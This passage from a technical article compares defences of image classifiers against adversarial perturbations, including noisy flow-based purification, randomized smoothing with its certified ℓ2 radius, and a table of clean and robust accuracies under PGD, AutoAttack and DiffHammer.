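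In the noisy version, resistance to informed attackers comes from randomness, which destroys information. The first stage of Collaert and colleagues' algorithm blends the image with fresh noise, although they describe it as running the flow backwards. They added the noise because they expected a deterministic flow to be easier to attack. The flow may be a slightly better denoiser than DiffPure's diffusion model, but the difference under DiffHammer is only about 2.5 percentage points, and each figure varied by about 1.4 points between runs.

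The noise is also too weak to hide a perturbation completely. After scaling, an 8/255 perturbation shifts each pixel value by about 0.027, much less than the noise. But across all 3,072 values, these shifts add up to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the perturbation.

Randomized smoothing can use noise to provide a guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, as *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) explains. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.58. A diffusion model can denoise each copy first, which improves accuracy without affecting the guarantee. Estimating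 p requires many copies, so the classifier has to run many times for each image.

### The defences side by side

The table compares all these classifiers, but their robust accuracies cannot all be ranked against each other. PGD and AutoAttack target only the classifier, while the boundary attack in the second row also had to evade a detector, and DiffHammer also targeted the purifier. The ℓ2 bound in the second row is far smaller than the ℓ2 distance that an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows. Collaert and colleagues ran DiffHammer on random samples of 512 images. ImageNet-100 is easier than ImageNet. An empty cell means the studies behind that row report no comparable figure.

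| Classifier | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Bound and attack | Guarantee | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible residual network | CIFAR-10 | 90.00% | 7.71% | ℓ∞ 8/255, PGD | none of practical size | one run |
| Flow with likelihood test | CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 0% | ℓ2 0.13, adapted boundary attack | none | one run |
| Flow, β = 1 | ImageNet-100 | 51.12% | | | none | 9.2 GFLOPs |
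| Adversarially trained, RobustBench leader | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.28% | ℓ∞ 8/255, AutoAttack | none | one run |
| Adversarially trained vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 95.76% | 74.97% | ℓ∞ 8/255, AutoAttack | none | one run |
| Adversarially trained, RobustBench leader | ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% | ℓ∞ 4/255, AutoAttack | none | one run |
| Diffusion classifier | ImageNet-100 | 90.30% | | | only with randomized smoothing | 415,056 GFLOPs |
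| Autoregressive classifier, A-VARC+ | ImageNet-100 | 89.32% | | | none | 4,649 GFLOPs |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | CIFAR-10 | 96.00% | 1.17% | ℓ∞ 8/255, DiffHammer | none | 0.02 s, about 120 times the classifier alone |
| FlowPure, with noise | CIFAR-10 | 89.60% | 43.12% | ℓ∞ 8/255, DiffHammer | none | 0.02 s, about 120 times the classifier alone |
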